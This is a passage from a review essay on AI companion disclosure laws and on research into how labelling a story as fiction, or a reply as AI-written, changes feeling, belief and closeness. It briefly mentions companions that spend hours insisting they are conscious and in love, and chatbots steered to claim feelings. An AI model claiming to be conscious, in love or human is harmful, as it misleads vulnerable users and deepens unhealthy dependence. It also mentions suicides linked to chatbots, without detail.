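An experiment by Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues, reported in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), supports the claim about confiding. A virtual human on a screen interviewed people about their health. The researchers led some of them to believe that a computer was controlling it and others that a person was. Those who believed it was a computer said they were less afraid of disclosing things and made less effort to present themselves well. They also showed their sadness more strongly, and observers judged them more willing to open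 up.

This is close to the evidence Laestadius and Campos-Castillo need, because people's beliefs about who was listening changed how they behaved. It also counts against the view that knowledge never affects people's social reactions. But a health interview with a stranger is unlike a conversation with a companion the user has known for two years and whose good opinion they may have come to care about. The experiment also didn't remind anyone of something they already knew.

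People may also misjudge how safe it is to confide in a companion. It won't spread a user's secrets at school, but the company behind it stores what she types. Campos-Castillo points out in Higley's interview that companion platforms don't have the legal duties of confidentiality that therapists have. A user who knows that her companion is software may still not know who can read her messages. If a notice that no human is in the conversation makes her feel that her secrets are safe, it may mislead her even though it is true. A notice about who can see the conversation would be more useful to her.

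### Does confiding in a machine create closeness?

Campos-Castillo cites decades of research showing that sharing intimate details can strengthen attachment. Most of that research is about people confiding in other people, so it might not apply when they confide in a program.

In a 2018 study by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, about 100 people had a text conversation with what they believed was either a chatbot or a person, and talked about either their feelings or plain facts. A person wrote the replies in both cases. Talking about feelings had much the same emotional and relational effects whether people thought they were talking to a chatbot or a person. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, and a single conversation cannot produce a lasting bond. But the result makes it plausible that confiding in something they believe is a machine makes people feel closer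 to it.

How the companion responds probably matters as well. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that when someone confides something sensitive, an inappropriate reply can worsen their distress. In one test it describes, experimenters sent more than 1,000 messages about crises to five companion apps, and more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. So a reminder that led people to confide more could harm them even if it did not make them more attached.

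### Would a reminder make people confide more?

The weakest part of Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument is their inference, from what is known about confiding, that reminders could increase attachment. They doubt that reminders reduce attachment because users already know they are talking to an AI. But this also counts against their own prediction. If a user already confides in her companion because no human is listening, reminding her of that gives her no new reason to say more.

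The reminder could still affect users by bringing to mind that the companion is artificial, but it is hard to say in which direction. A woman who is telling her companion about an affair when the notice appears might feel relieved that no person is hearing this and say more, or she might feel foolish for telling it to a program and stop. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about the first reaction, and Bores hopes for the second. Both seem realistic, and the same person might have either at different times.

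### Sadness and suicide

The argument that reminders make people sad does not depend on users confiding in the chatbot. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on the "bittersweet paradox" of emotional connection with AI, in which users draw support from a chatbot but are also sad because they know it isn't human. If so, knowing that the chatbot is artificial does affect these users' feelings, but it hurts them without ending the bond. This leaves open whether a notice would add to the sadness they already feel, and whether any added sadness would last more than a minute or two. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect the harm to depend on the conversation. A reminder may hurt someone who came because she was lonely, and hardly bother someone who is chatting about football.

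Their most serious warning is that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in a person who wants to be with the companion and is told that they can't be in this reality. They base this on very few cases. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. In Higley's interview, she adds that, according to the Washington Post, two teenagers who died had both repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community whose members try to move to alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress and mental health problems caused both.

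These cases suggest that some young people in crisis have thought of a chatbot as living somewhere they could go, but they are not evidence that a reminder gave anyone that idea or made it more dangerous. One could argue instead that a person with this hope needs to be told that no such place exists. New York's notice doesn't include that information, since a companion could be "not a human" and still live in another world.

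It would still be sensible to withhold an automatic notice from someone who has just written that she wants to die. New York and California both require companies to refer such users to crisis services, and a routine reminder could only distract from that. But New York's reminder rule has no exception for a crisis. If the three hours run out at that moment, a company that withholds the notice could in principle face a penalty.

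### Children and people who lose track

The best reply to the backfire argument is that some people do not know, or do not keep hold of what they know. Suppose that learning the truth lowers a confused user's attachment by 3 points on some scale, and that a reminder raises an informed user's attachment by 0.1. Then

average change = (share confused × −3) + (share informed × 0.1)

Notices raise average attachment by about 0.04 if 2% of adults are confused, and lower it by about 0.5 if 20% of children are. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same notice could backfire among adults and protect children. California's rule, which requires reminders only for minors, makes sense if the real figures are roughly similar.

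There are no good figures for children. JCOTS thinks minors may be more susceptible to emotional harm because they are still developing, but it notes that scientific evidence about their use of chatbots is limited and that harm to adults has been documented too. Paul Harris's work on imagination suggests that knowing a chatbot is artificial may also help the youngest children less.

The calculation also treats every notice alike, though a confused user should learn the truth from the first one. Later notices go to people who have already read it. Repeating them makes sense only if people can start a conversation knowing what they are talking to and become less sure as it goes on, which does seem to happen to some. JCOTS describes "delusional spirals" in which long conversations draw users away from reality, and mentions that the New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises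 linked to chatbots within a year. A reminder might help someone whose companion has spent three hours insisting that it is conscious and in love with her, but she would have to believe it over everything the companion has just told her. Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human deals with part of that problem directly.

### When to remind people, and how to find out

Oduro agrees with Laestadius and Campos-Castillo that users mostly know they are talking to an AI, and that reminding them of this is not the best protection. She still recommends frequent reminders, but ones that cover the system's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. She wants companies to show them during emotionally heavy exchanges, which is when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most likely to hurt. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because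 a warning about dependence may give users new information, though a user in distress may not notice the difference.

Only a trial can settle whether reminders protect users or backfire. Campos-Castillo said in February 2026 that there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. She thinks they may strengthen attachment, but she infers this from research on other questions. In August, JCOTS was still weighing the risk of doing nothing against the risk of passing laws with "untested policy solutions".

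Since November 2025, companies have had to remind adult users of AI companions every three hours in New York, but not in California. Researchers could roughly test the effect of reminders by comparing how users in the two states changed after that date, provided that companies did not show the same notices everywhere. Comparing New Yorkers who saw a reminder with those who did not would be misleading. Only people who talk for three hours at a stretch see one, and they were probably more attached to begin with, so the reminders would look harmful even if they had no effect.

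A better study would randomly assign people who reach the three-hour mark to see a notice that the companion is not human, an equally long notice to take a break, Oduro's warning about dependence, or nothing. If the first two notices had the same effect, the cause would be the interruption rather than the disclosure. California's reminder for minors can't be used to distinguish these effects, because it combines both messages in one notice. The researchers would need to record how much people confided afterwards and how long they stayed, and ask them the next day how lonely they felt. They would also need a plan for participants in crisis, because whether those people see a notice should not be decided at random.

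## What labelling a story as fiction does to feeling and belief

Long before any law required a chatbot to identify itself as AI, psychologists tested a similar notice on films and stories. They give everyone the same film or story, tell some people that it really happened and others that it was made up, and compare what the two groups feel or believe.

### Sad films

In 2009 the psychologist Thalia Goldstein showed people sad film clips, presenting two as fictional and two as factual, and also asked them to remember a sad event from their own lives. The clips and the memories made them equally sad, but the memories made them more anxious, according to Futility Closet's *Safe Tears* (2019). Relkov (2013) notes in a summary of the study that the clips affected viewers more if they had lived through something similar.

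Goldstein suggested that people do not mind intense sadness as long as it comes without anxiety, which might explain why they seek out sad stories. But knowing that a story is invented can't have kept the anxiety low, because the clips presented as fact caused no more anxiety than those presented as fiction.

The equal ratings are weak evidence about the effect of knowing whether a story is true, because Goldstein took the clips from popular films such as *Kramer vs. Kramer*. Viewers who were told that the story was true could still see that they were watching Dustin Hoffman. Another 2009 study, by the communication researchers LaMarre and Landreville, compared a documentary about the Rwandan genocide with a feature film about it. People felt guiltier after the documentary but no more disgusted. However, the two films differed in much more than whether they were true.

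### Clips that could be real or staged

Sperduti, Arcangeli and colleagues (2016), in *The paradox of fiction*, solved both problems by choosing realistic clips that could carry either label. In Paris, 29 young adults watched 36 silent clips, each about four and a half seconds long. The word REAL or FICTION appeared before each block of nine, and the researchers told them that the fictional clips came from mock documentaries. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with bodily arousal. Participants then watched the clips again without labels and rated how intense their emotion was from 0 to 7.

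The fiction label lowered the average rating for unpleasant clips from 5.48 to 5.02, about 0.4 standard deviations, but made no reliable difference for pleasant or neutral clips. Skin conductance hardly changed, averaging 0.44 for unpleasant clips labelled real and 0.42 for those labelled fictional. Sperduti and colleagues concluded that emotions about fiction are genuine and physically robust, but that people automatically tone down how they feel.

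The difference between participants' ratings and their physical responses is less clear than it looks, because the electrodes recorded the first viewing and the ratings came from the second. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected weaker feelings about fiction, and they could adjust their ratings to match more easily than they could control their sweating.

A bigger problem is that the labels barely changed what people believed. Participants rated how fictional each clip was, from 0 (real) to 7 (fictional). Unpleasant clips labelled as fiction scored only 2.15, compared with 1.46 for those with the other label, so most viewers apparently still took the "fictional" clips to be real. Someone who was sure a clip was staged might have felt much less.

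### A larger test of the body's response

Several of the same researchers tried again with photographs and asked people each time whether they believed the label. In *Phenomenal, bodily and brain correlates of fictional reappraisal*, Makowski, Sperduti and colleagues (2019) showed 33 people 96 pictures, half of them neutral and half of things like car crashes and surgery. They told the participants that some pictures showed real events and others showed actors, props and make-up.

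This time the label did affect the body's response, though only slightly. Unpleasant pictures labelled as simulations produced a skin conductance response about 0.09 standard deviations smaller than those labelled real, and the researchers put the probability of a true decrease at 97%. A brain response linked to emotional arousal, measured 400 to 700 milliseconds after the picture appeared, fell by 0.10. Makowski and colleagues think their earlier studies missed the change in skin conductance partly because they had too little data. The averages in those studies had differed in the same direction.

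Ratings of intensity fell by more, about 0.25 standard deviations. They depended on whether the person believed the picture was staged, while skin conductance and the brain response depended on which label had appeared. Makowski and colleagues suggest that a label sets up an expectation that affects the first response, and that the rating comes later, after the viewer has decided what to believe.

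But the experiment randomized only the labels, not what people believed. People accepted the "simulation" label only a little more than half of the time, and a viewer who felt little at a picture may have concluded that it was fake. The researchers suspect something like this happened with heart rate. Hearts slow briefly when people see something unpleasant, and they slowed more when people judged an unpleasant picture to be staged. Either the slowing influenced the judgement, or looking for signs of fakery took extra attention, which also slows the heart.

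Imagining a scene as fiction may also change how people react to what they see next. In *Buffering effect of fiction on negative emotions* (2024), people who had imagined unpleasant scenes as part of a film then reacted less strongly to new unpleasant pictures than people who had imagined witnessing the scenes themselves. In the first of its four experiments, with 190 people, the film group described what a character would feel, while the others described what they would feel. Thinking about someone else may therefore explain part of the difference, and imagining a bystander had a similar but weaker effect.

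### What readers believe after a story

People who know that a story is invented may still believe what it implies about the world. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied this by measuring what they call transportation, a state of absorption in which a reader's attention, mental images and feelings all centre on the story. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it."

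Three of the four experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. Some students read that it came from a newspaper, and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In one experiment, a third group read that it was a doctor's dream. The label generally did not affect how absorbed the students were or what they believed afterwards about violence and psychiatric patients. Students who were more absorbed held beliefs more consistent with the story, whatever its label.

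Many students didn't register the label, though. In the first experiment, 32 of 97 later got it wrong or said they didn't know. Among students in the second experiment who remembered it correctly, those who read the newspaper version were more willing to restrict psychiatric patients than those who read the fiction version. The third experiment came close to the same result, but the first found no such difference on that question. Excluding the students who forgot the label may also have made the newspaper and fiction groups less comparable.

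Green and Brock fixed this in their fourth experiment by making students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they began. The new story was about a boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg without food, who do not turn on each other. Of the 165 students who read it, only 11 later got the label wrong. Readers agreed more with statements about loyalty and friendship than people who had not read the story, averaging 4.75 versus 4.50 on a seven-point scale. The label again made no detectable difference.

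How people read did make a difference. Students who had to look for words that a nine-year-old would not understand were less absorbed than the others, and their beliefs changed less (4.65, compared with 4.86 for ordinary readers).

### Fact, fiction and fake

Appel and Malečkar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, added a third label for the mall murder story, "fake", meaning an untrue story that someone had passed off as true. They assigned 186 members of a British online panel to read the story under one of the three labels or to read an unrelated story.

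| Label | Readers | Belief that psychiatric patients are dangerous (1 to 7) | Absorption (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction | 36 | 4.79 | 4.41 |
| Fiction | 40 | 4.94 | 4.28 |
| Fake | 40 | 4.46 | 3.85 |
| Unrelated story, no label | 70 | 3.90 | 4.06 |

Compared with the unrelated story, the murder story increased belief in the danger under every label, by 0.96 standard deviations for non-fiction, 1.12 for fiction and 0.59 for fake. The difference between fiction and fake was 0.48 standard deviations, which Appel and Malečkar attribute to readers being less absorbed in a story they knew to be a lie. The fake story was less persuasive than non-fiction only among readers who enjoy thinking hard.

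This partly supports what Colin Radford and Noël Carroll said about the woman with the invented lover. Both thought that discovering a lie ends the listener's pity, and here the word "fake" reduced people's involvement. But these readers knew about the lie before they started, so they never discovered that someone had fooled them.

### Disbelief takes effort

The usual explanation for why labels do so little comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whose work Green and Brock build on. It goes roughly like this:

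1. People accept a statement by default when they read or hear it.
2. Rejecting the statement is a separate step that takes effort.
3. An absorbed reader has little attention to spare for that step and doesn't want to interrupt the story.
4. Stories usually imply their lessons without arguing for them, so nothing prompts the reader to object.

If this is right, a person can know throughout that a story is invented and never use that knowledge to correct a particular belief. One of Green and Brock's experiments is consistent with this. They asked students to go back and circle anything in the story that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 things each, and the rest circled about 11. But finding a story unconvincing may also stop a reader from becoming absorbed.

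The psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested whether warnings help. In their 2006 experiments, students read short stories containing false statements about the world and later gave some of these as answers in a general knowledge test. Warning students that the stories contained errors did not reduce this. Using easier stories, which should have left readers with more attention for checking, did not help either. Making students press a key each time they noticed an error did help, though they still picked up some of the false statements. So the readers seem to have lacked a prompt to check more than the capacity to do it. A reminder every three hours that an AI is artificial is much more like the warning than the key press.

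The word-hunting result fits the effort account less well. If disbelief takes effort, students busy with a second task should have had less to spare for it and believed more of the story, but they believed less. Absorption itself seems to cause some of the persuasion, perhaps by making events vivid or making readers care about the characters. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) also reports newer evidence that attention to a story rises and falls, and that absorbed people still think about themselves and the real world.

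Readers may also have decent reasons to ignore a fiction label, since knowing that this particular girl did not exist is no evidence that psychiatric patients are harmless. In a separate survey by Appel and Malečkar, 135 students rated the trustworthiness of news stories at 4.15 out of 5, fiction at 2.71 and fake stories at 1.70, so they understood the labels. They also expected fiction to be the most absorbing of the three. A fiction label could therefore make readers trust a story less while drawing them further into it, and the two effects might cancel out.

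Some evidence suggests that people learn more from stories they think are true. *Amazing but true* (2014) reports that readers preferred stories labelled as non-fiction and seemed to rely more on factual stories when revising their view of reality. But any advantage of a label may fade. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Appel and Richter found that fiction became more persuasive after time had passed, possibly because people forget where they got an idea before they forget the idea.

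### How much could these studies have missed?

A study that finds no difference between two labels may simply have been too small to find it. As a rule of thumb, a study needs about

people per group = 16 ÷ *d*²

to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. In Green and Brock's fourth experiment, reading the story at all moved beliefs by about 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose that knowing it was fiction had removed half of that effect, which most people would call substantial protection. The difference between the labels would then be 0.2, and the study would have needed 400 people per group. It had 84 in one and 81 in the other, so it would have missed the difference about three times in four.

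The same argument applies to skin conductance, where the 2016 result was null but the 2019 result showed a small effect. Green and Brock got four null results using two different stories, which makes a large effect of the fiction label unlikely but doesn't show that knowing a story is fiction has no effect.

### The philosophers' predictions

Labelling something as fiction weakens people's feelings about it, but most of the feeling remains. Some weakening is expected if people feel for characters because they partly believe in them, and a defender of this theory could fairly reply that most of the feeling remains because many viewers did not believe the labels. The thought theory can also explain a small drop, because a label can draw attention away from the content. A viewer who is looking for props and make-up in a picture of a car crash is presumably thinking less about the victims.

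The 2016 study seemed to support the idea that emotion starts before thought, because the label changed the later ratings but not the bodily response. The 2019 study weakens that support, but it does not refute the idea, because the label came several seconds before the picture and could have prepared people for it.

Ratings of how strongly people feel can't test Kendall Walton's idea of quasi-emotion, but the results on belief count against the idea that make-believe stays separate from the rest of life. British readers thought worse of real psychiatric patients after reading about the mall murder, even though they knew it was fiction.

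### From a story to a companion

It is uncertain how far this research applies to AI companions, which, unlike novels, reply to the user and have no fixed end. Most of the experiments on feeling also used very brief material. *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing* argues that clips of a few seconds may not let viewers become immersed, and instead uses 25 minutes of a real police interview with a murder suspect, which is still short compared with months of conversation with an AI companion.

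An AI label might weaken feelings more than a fiction label does. Someone who learns that a murder story is fiction can still be upset that such murders happen, but it is less obvious what could still move a user who learns that an AI wrote "I missed you".

The closest comparison comes from *The Paradox of Fiction Revisited*, a study of social rejection that grew out of a drama course for student teachers in Helsinki. In one exercise, partners were deliberately rude or uninterested. One student knew they were acting on instructions and still felt "slightly annoyed and taken aback". The study found fairly similar bodily responses to acted and real rejection. The partners responded to the participant, as an AI companion does, and directed the slight at the participant rather than a character. But they were humans in the same room, so the result can't show how people would respond to a program.

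How trustworthy an AI companion seems may affect people's beliefs more than the knowledge that it is artificial. Appel and Mara (2013), in *The Persuasive Influence of a Fictional Character's Trustworthiness*, proposed that signs of trustworthiness within a story influence readers more than whether it is labelled fact or fiction. In their experiment, a trustworthy character who recommended fuel-saving driving strengthened readers' intentions to drive that way. Advice from a companion that has been kind and reliable for weeks could be more persuasive for the same reason.

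Telling users that a companion is an AI resembles labelling a story as fiction, because both identify what something is without accusing anyone of deceit. A user who learns that a company designed the companion's affection to sell subscriptions is more like the readers in Appel and Malečkar's study whose story was labelled "fake". Those readers were less absorbed and less persuaded than readers whose story was labelled "fiction", although the story still changed their minds.

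## How an AI label changes empathy and closeness in a single conversation

Psychologists have also run labelling experiments with kind replies instead of stories, telling some people that a person wrote the reply they received and others that an AI did. The results are the best evidence that knowing an AI is artificial weakens what people feel.

### Feeling heard

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with and sent each person a reply. They separately varied who wrote the reply and who the recipient thought wrote it, so some labels were false. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI.

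An AI may write more comforting replies than a stranger does and still lose some of that advantage when people learn that an AI wrote them. Only the loss is an effect of the label. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review the research in *AI-Generated Empathy* and find both the advantage and the loss across the literature.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of the label by using only AI-written replies in nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds for a reply supposedly written by either an AI or another participant. Those who believed a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic. Across the studies, people also felt more positive and fewer negative emotions when the reply was labeled as human. The results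 held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models.

Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the first study with 272 people and a newer model in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025). The average empathy rating was 9.2 out of 10 under the human label and 8.5 under the AI label. The label made a clear difference, but people who knew that a machine wrote the reply still found it very empathic.

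Rubin and colleagues also found that the label matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. They had the AI write replies that stressed either understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* Replies that stressed understanding got almost the same ratings under both labels, while the other two kinds were rated higher under the human label. This makes sense because a reader can tell from the words alone whether a reply shows an understanding of why she is upset, but has to rely on her beliefs about the author to judge whether the author shares her sadness.

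Some people in the human group suspected that their partner had used AI, and they rated the reply as less empathic. Their suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or a reply that seemed cold may have made them suspicious. If suspicion lowered the ratings, the experiments underestimate the effect of fully believing that a human wrote the reply.

### Closeness after personal questions

Psychologists can make two strangers feel close within an hour by having them take turns answering increasingly personal questions. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used a 15-minute text version of this method with 334 university students in Germany. The students answered eight questions, including one about their most treasured memory, and read their partner's answer after each one.

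Participants read a partner's answers that had been written in advance, either by six students in a laboratory or by Google's PaLM 2 model for six invented students. In each group, the researchers told half of the participants that their partner was human and half that it was an AI. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

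| Who wrote the answers? | Closeness when told "human" (1 to 9) | Closeness when told "AI" (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| An AI | 4.48 | about 3.7 |
| Both together | 4.17 | 3.72 |

The AI label lowered closeness by 0.45 of a step. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's success under the human label to self-disclosure, because its answers used more words about the self, emotions and other people. The paper's full title says that the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit that description, but the test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label was inconclusive.

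Participants also chose a picture before the personal questions, when they knew only their partner's name, age, home and subject of study. Those who thought they had an AI partner started about 0.27 of a step behind those who thought they had a human partner, which was more than half of the final gap. Kleinert and colleagues deliberately compared the final ratings because they considered people's initial attitude to AI part of what they were studying. During the conversation, closeness rose almost as much with a supposed AI (1.03 steps) as with a supposed human (1.21 steps), and the difference between the two increases could easily be chance.

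Participants also wrote less when their partner was labelled an AI, averaging 182 words compared with 198 for a supposed human, though the share of personal and emotional words was the same. Those who wrote more felt closer to their partner. Perhaps people made less effort for an AI and felt less close as a result, or perhaps they wrote less because they already felt less close.

### How large is the effect?

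Researchers compare results from different rating scales by using an effect size called *d*:

*d* = (average under the human label − average under the AI label) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much ratings vary among people given the same label. When ratings form a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, had 1,050 people read four exchanges in which a patient asks about topics such as giving up smoking or a colonoscopy. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them, but the researchers attributed them to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. People rated the advice as more empathic when it was attributed to a doctor than when it was attributed to an AI (*d* = 0.27,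 confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42). They rated advice attributed to a doctor working with an AI as no more empathic than advice attributed to an AI alone.

A *d* of 0.27 means that the average rating was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower under the AI label than under the human label. If the ratings under each label formed a bell curve, the two curves would share 89% of their area, so you could hardly tell from one person's rating which label they had seen. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the human label would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

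| Study | What people rated | *d* | Overlap of the two curves | Chance that the person with the human label gives the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness to a partner | about 0.25 | 90% | 57% |
| Reis and colleagues | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 | 89% | 58% |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy of a reply about their own life | 0.34 | 87% | 59% |
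| Zhao | The same | 0.47 | 81% | 63% |

The last two columns assume that ratings follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true when many people choose the top of the scale. A small average effect, such as a *d* of 0.27, could mean that everyone rates the AI slightly lower, or that most people don't care about the label and a few are repelled by it. These experiments can't easily distinguish the two because each person saw only one label.

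### Can an AI that people recognise comfort them as much as a human?

For someone deciding whether to confide in an AI or a person, the useful comparison is between an AI's reply and a person's reply when both are labeled correctly. The AI's better writing helps its reply and the AI label hurts it, and in several studies the two effects roughly cancel out.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that people in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were true. In Kleinert's study, the averages under true labels were also close, at 3.85 for humans and about 3.7 for the AI.

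Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that people rated an AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained helpers, even when the replies were labeled. Participants read descriptions of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a crisis line volunteer. Without labels, the AI's replies scored 0.83 points higher for compassion on a five-point scale. Labels cut that lead by more than half, to 0.38. However, the participants were judging replies to somebody else, so their ratings don't measure whether the replies would comfort the person receiving them. The result may also depend on who is judging. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study of 84 graduate students in clinical psychology in which the AI's advantage disappeared once they learned that a machine had written the text.

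The human messages in these studies came mostly from strangers who wrote a few sentences at a researcher's request. None of the experiments included a message from an old friend, which may comfort someone more than one from a stranger or an AI, even if it is clumsy.

### Choosing a human anyway

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who would get a reply from an AI, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In their first study, 152 people imagined sad situations, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source.

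In one study, people chose a human over the AI 57% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. When Wenger and colleagues instead used replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, or that crisis responders had written, the AI's rating advantage shrank to about 0.2 points and people chose humans 62% of the time.

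In the fourth study, Wenger and colleagues asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives and choose whether a human or an AI should answer each one, knowing that they would later receive two of the replies. They chose humans 58% of the time, but again rated the AI's replies slightly higher for empathy and for how heard they felt.

Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox", but people's choices and ratings may be consistent. People chose before reading the reply, so they may have underestimated the AI. They may also want something from a human that these ratings don't measure. The AI had no consistent advantage over high-quality human replies in how connected people felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed.

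Rubin and colleagues found stronger signs that people want to be heard by another person when they offered a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for the human reply, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. Some chose to wait even when the person would only read their story and not reply. Better writing from the AI could not have satisfied them, because they wanted somebody to know what had happened to them.

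In two of Wenger's four studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI over a human most of the time. People who install a companion app may well resemble that quarter more than the rest.

### Less feeling, or less credit?

Someone may find an AI's message comforting but still rate it low on empathy because she thinks machines cannot empathise. Her rating would then reflect her opinion about machines, and the label effect would show little about what she felt.

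Part of the label's effect seems to depend on what people are judging. In the medical study, the label lowered ratings of empathy and reliability but not of how easy the advice was to understand. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI label did not make messages about public policy less persuasive. If people simply disliked anything from an AI, they would presumably have rated it lower on everything.

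The usual explanation for the discount is that people value empathy because it takes the giver time and effort. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* says that a friend who listens gives up time and emotional energy, while a chatbot gives up nothing. But Wenger's participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones. They may have judged effort by how careful the text looked, without considering how little work it took to produce.

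The AI label also affects more than how much credit people give a reply. Rubin's participants reported their own emotions as well as their opinion of the reply, and their emotions were less positive under the AI label. Kleinert's participants wrote less to a supposed AI, which is a change in behaviour rather than an opinion about machines. These results are good evidence that the label weakens some feelings.

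An AI label may also make some people feel better. In Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, 600 people imagined arriving late for work and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about it to either a coworker or an AI, and then all heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought the message came from an AI were less anxious, scoring 3.19 on a five-point scale compared with 3.73 for those who thought it came from a coworker. This effect (*d* = 0.57) is larger than any in the table above. The AI group was also less afraid that their supporter was judging them. A second study, with 1,099 people, had similar results even when the human was a stranger on a support hotline.

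This fits the view that people are less guarded with something they know is a machine. But both studies used an imagined scene, and Raveendhran and Foulk ran them in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In a third study, people described a real unpleasant encounter to either GPT-3.5 or a person. They were again less afraid of being judged by the AI, but no less anxious or stressed afterwards. The AI and the person also gave different replies, so the study can't isolate the effect of the label.

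Rubin's results and Raveendhran and Foulk's may both be right if the label makes a kind message feel less warm but also makes it less embarrassing to need one. Someone who was told off for being late may care more about the embarrassment, while someone who is grieving may care more about the warmth. A study could test this by giving the same labels to people with each kind of problem and asking both groups how they feel.

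Raveendhran and Foulk also had people chat with GPT-4o, telling some that it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI were more likely to say that its empathy had exceeded their expectations. Before the chat, people had rated AI's capacity for empathy at only 2.8 out of 7, compared with 6.2 for humans. A reply can beat the lower expectation and still seem less empathic than the same words from a person, so this result is consistent with the lower empathy ratings in other studies.

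### Does the effect fade?

The label effect has persisted as models have improved. Zhao replaced the original GPT-4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a *d* of 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original study. With 272 people, the plausible range is roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the effect may not have grown, but nothing suggests that it has shrunk. We would expect this if people discount the reply because no person took the trouble to write it, which stays true even when a better model writes a more moving message.

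It is harder to tell whether people stop discounting AI as they get used to it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which experience partly overcame people's aversion to AI in general. Wakslak said in a press release quoted by Labroots (2024) that the effects on feeling heard may change. In Zhao's replication, people in the human group who suspected that AI had helped their partner did not rate the reply reliably lower. Zhao wonders whether such help has become more acceptable, but the sample may have been too small to detect the difference.

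To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the same people as they gain experience, or randomly assign people to use a chatbot for some weeks or not, and compare the two groups. Comparing existing users with non-users would not be enough, because people who mind talking to a machine are less likely to become users. In all of the experiments here, people had met their partner only minutes earlier, and its label was one of the few things they knew about it. After months of daily conversation, a user knows much more about her companion, and the fact that it is an AI may affect her feelings about it less.

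## Attachment and grief among users who know

Bonds take longer to form than the 15 minutes Kleinert's students spent on personal questions. Researchers have studied whether people become attached to something they know is software by giving volunteers a chatbot for several weeks, reading what users post when a company changes their companion, and interviewing people who are in love with a chatbot. Some users form strong bonds, but many others who chat with a companion every day for a study stop soon after it ends.

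### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people without changing its other abilities. Written instructions such as "be warm" were poorly suited to this because users can override them by asking for a different style. When simulated users did so halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

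The researchers therefore changed the model from the inside. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works on. Using thousands of paired replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and one avoiding it, the team trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations of one middle layer makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely:

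steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B by setting a parameter, λ, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The versions with a positive λ joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while those with a negative λ were cold and formal.

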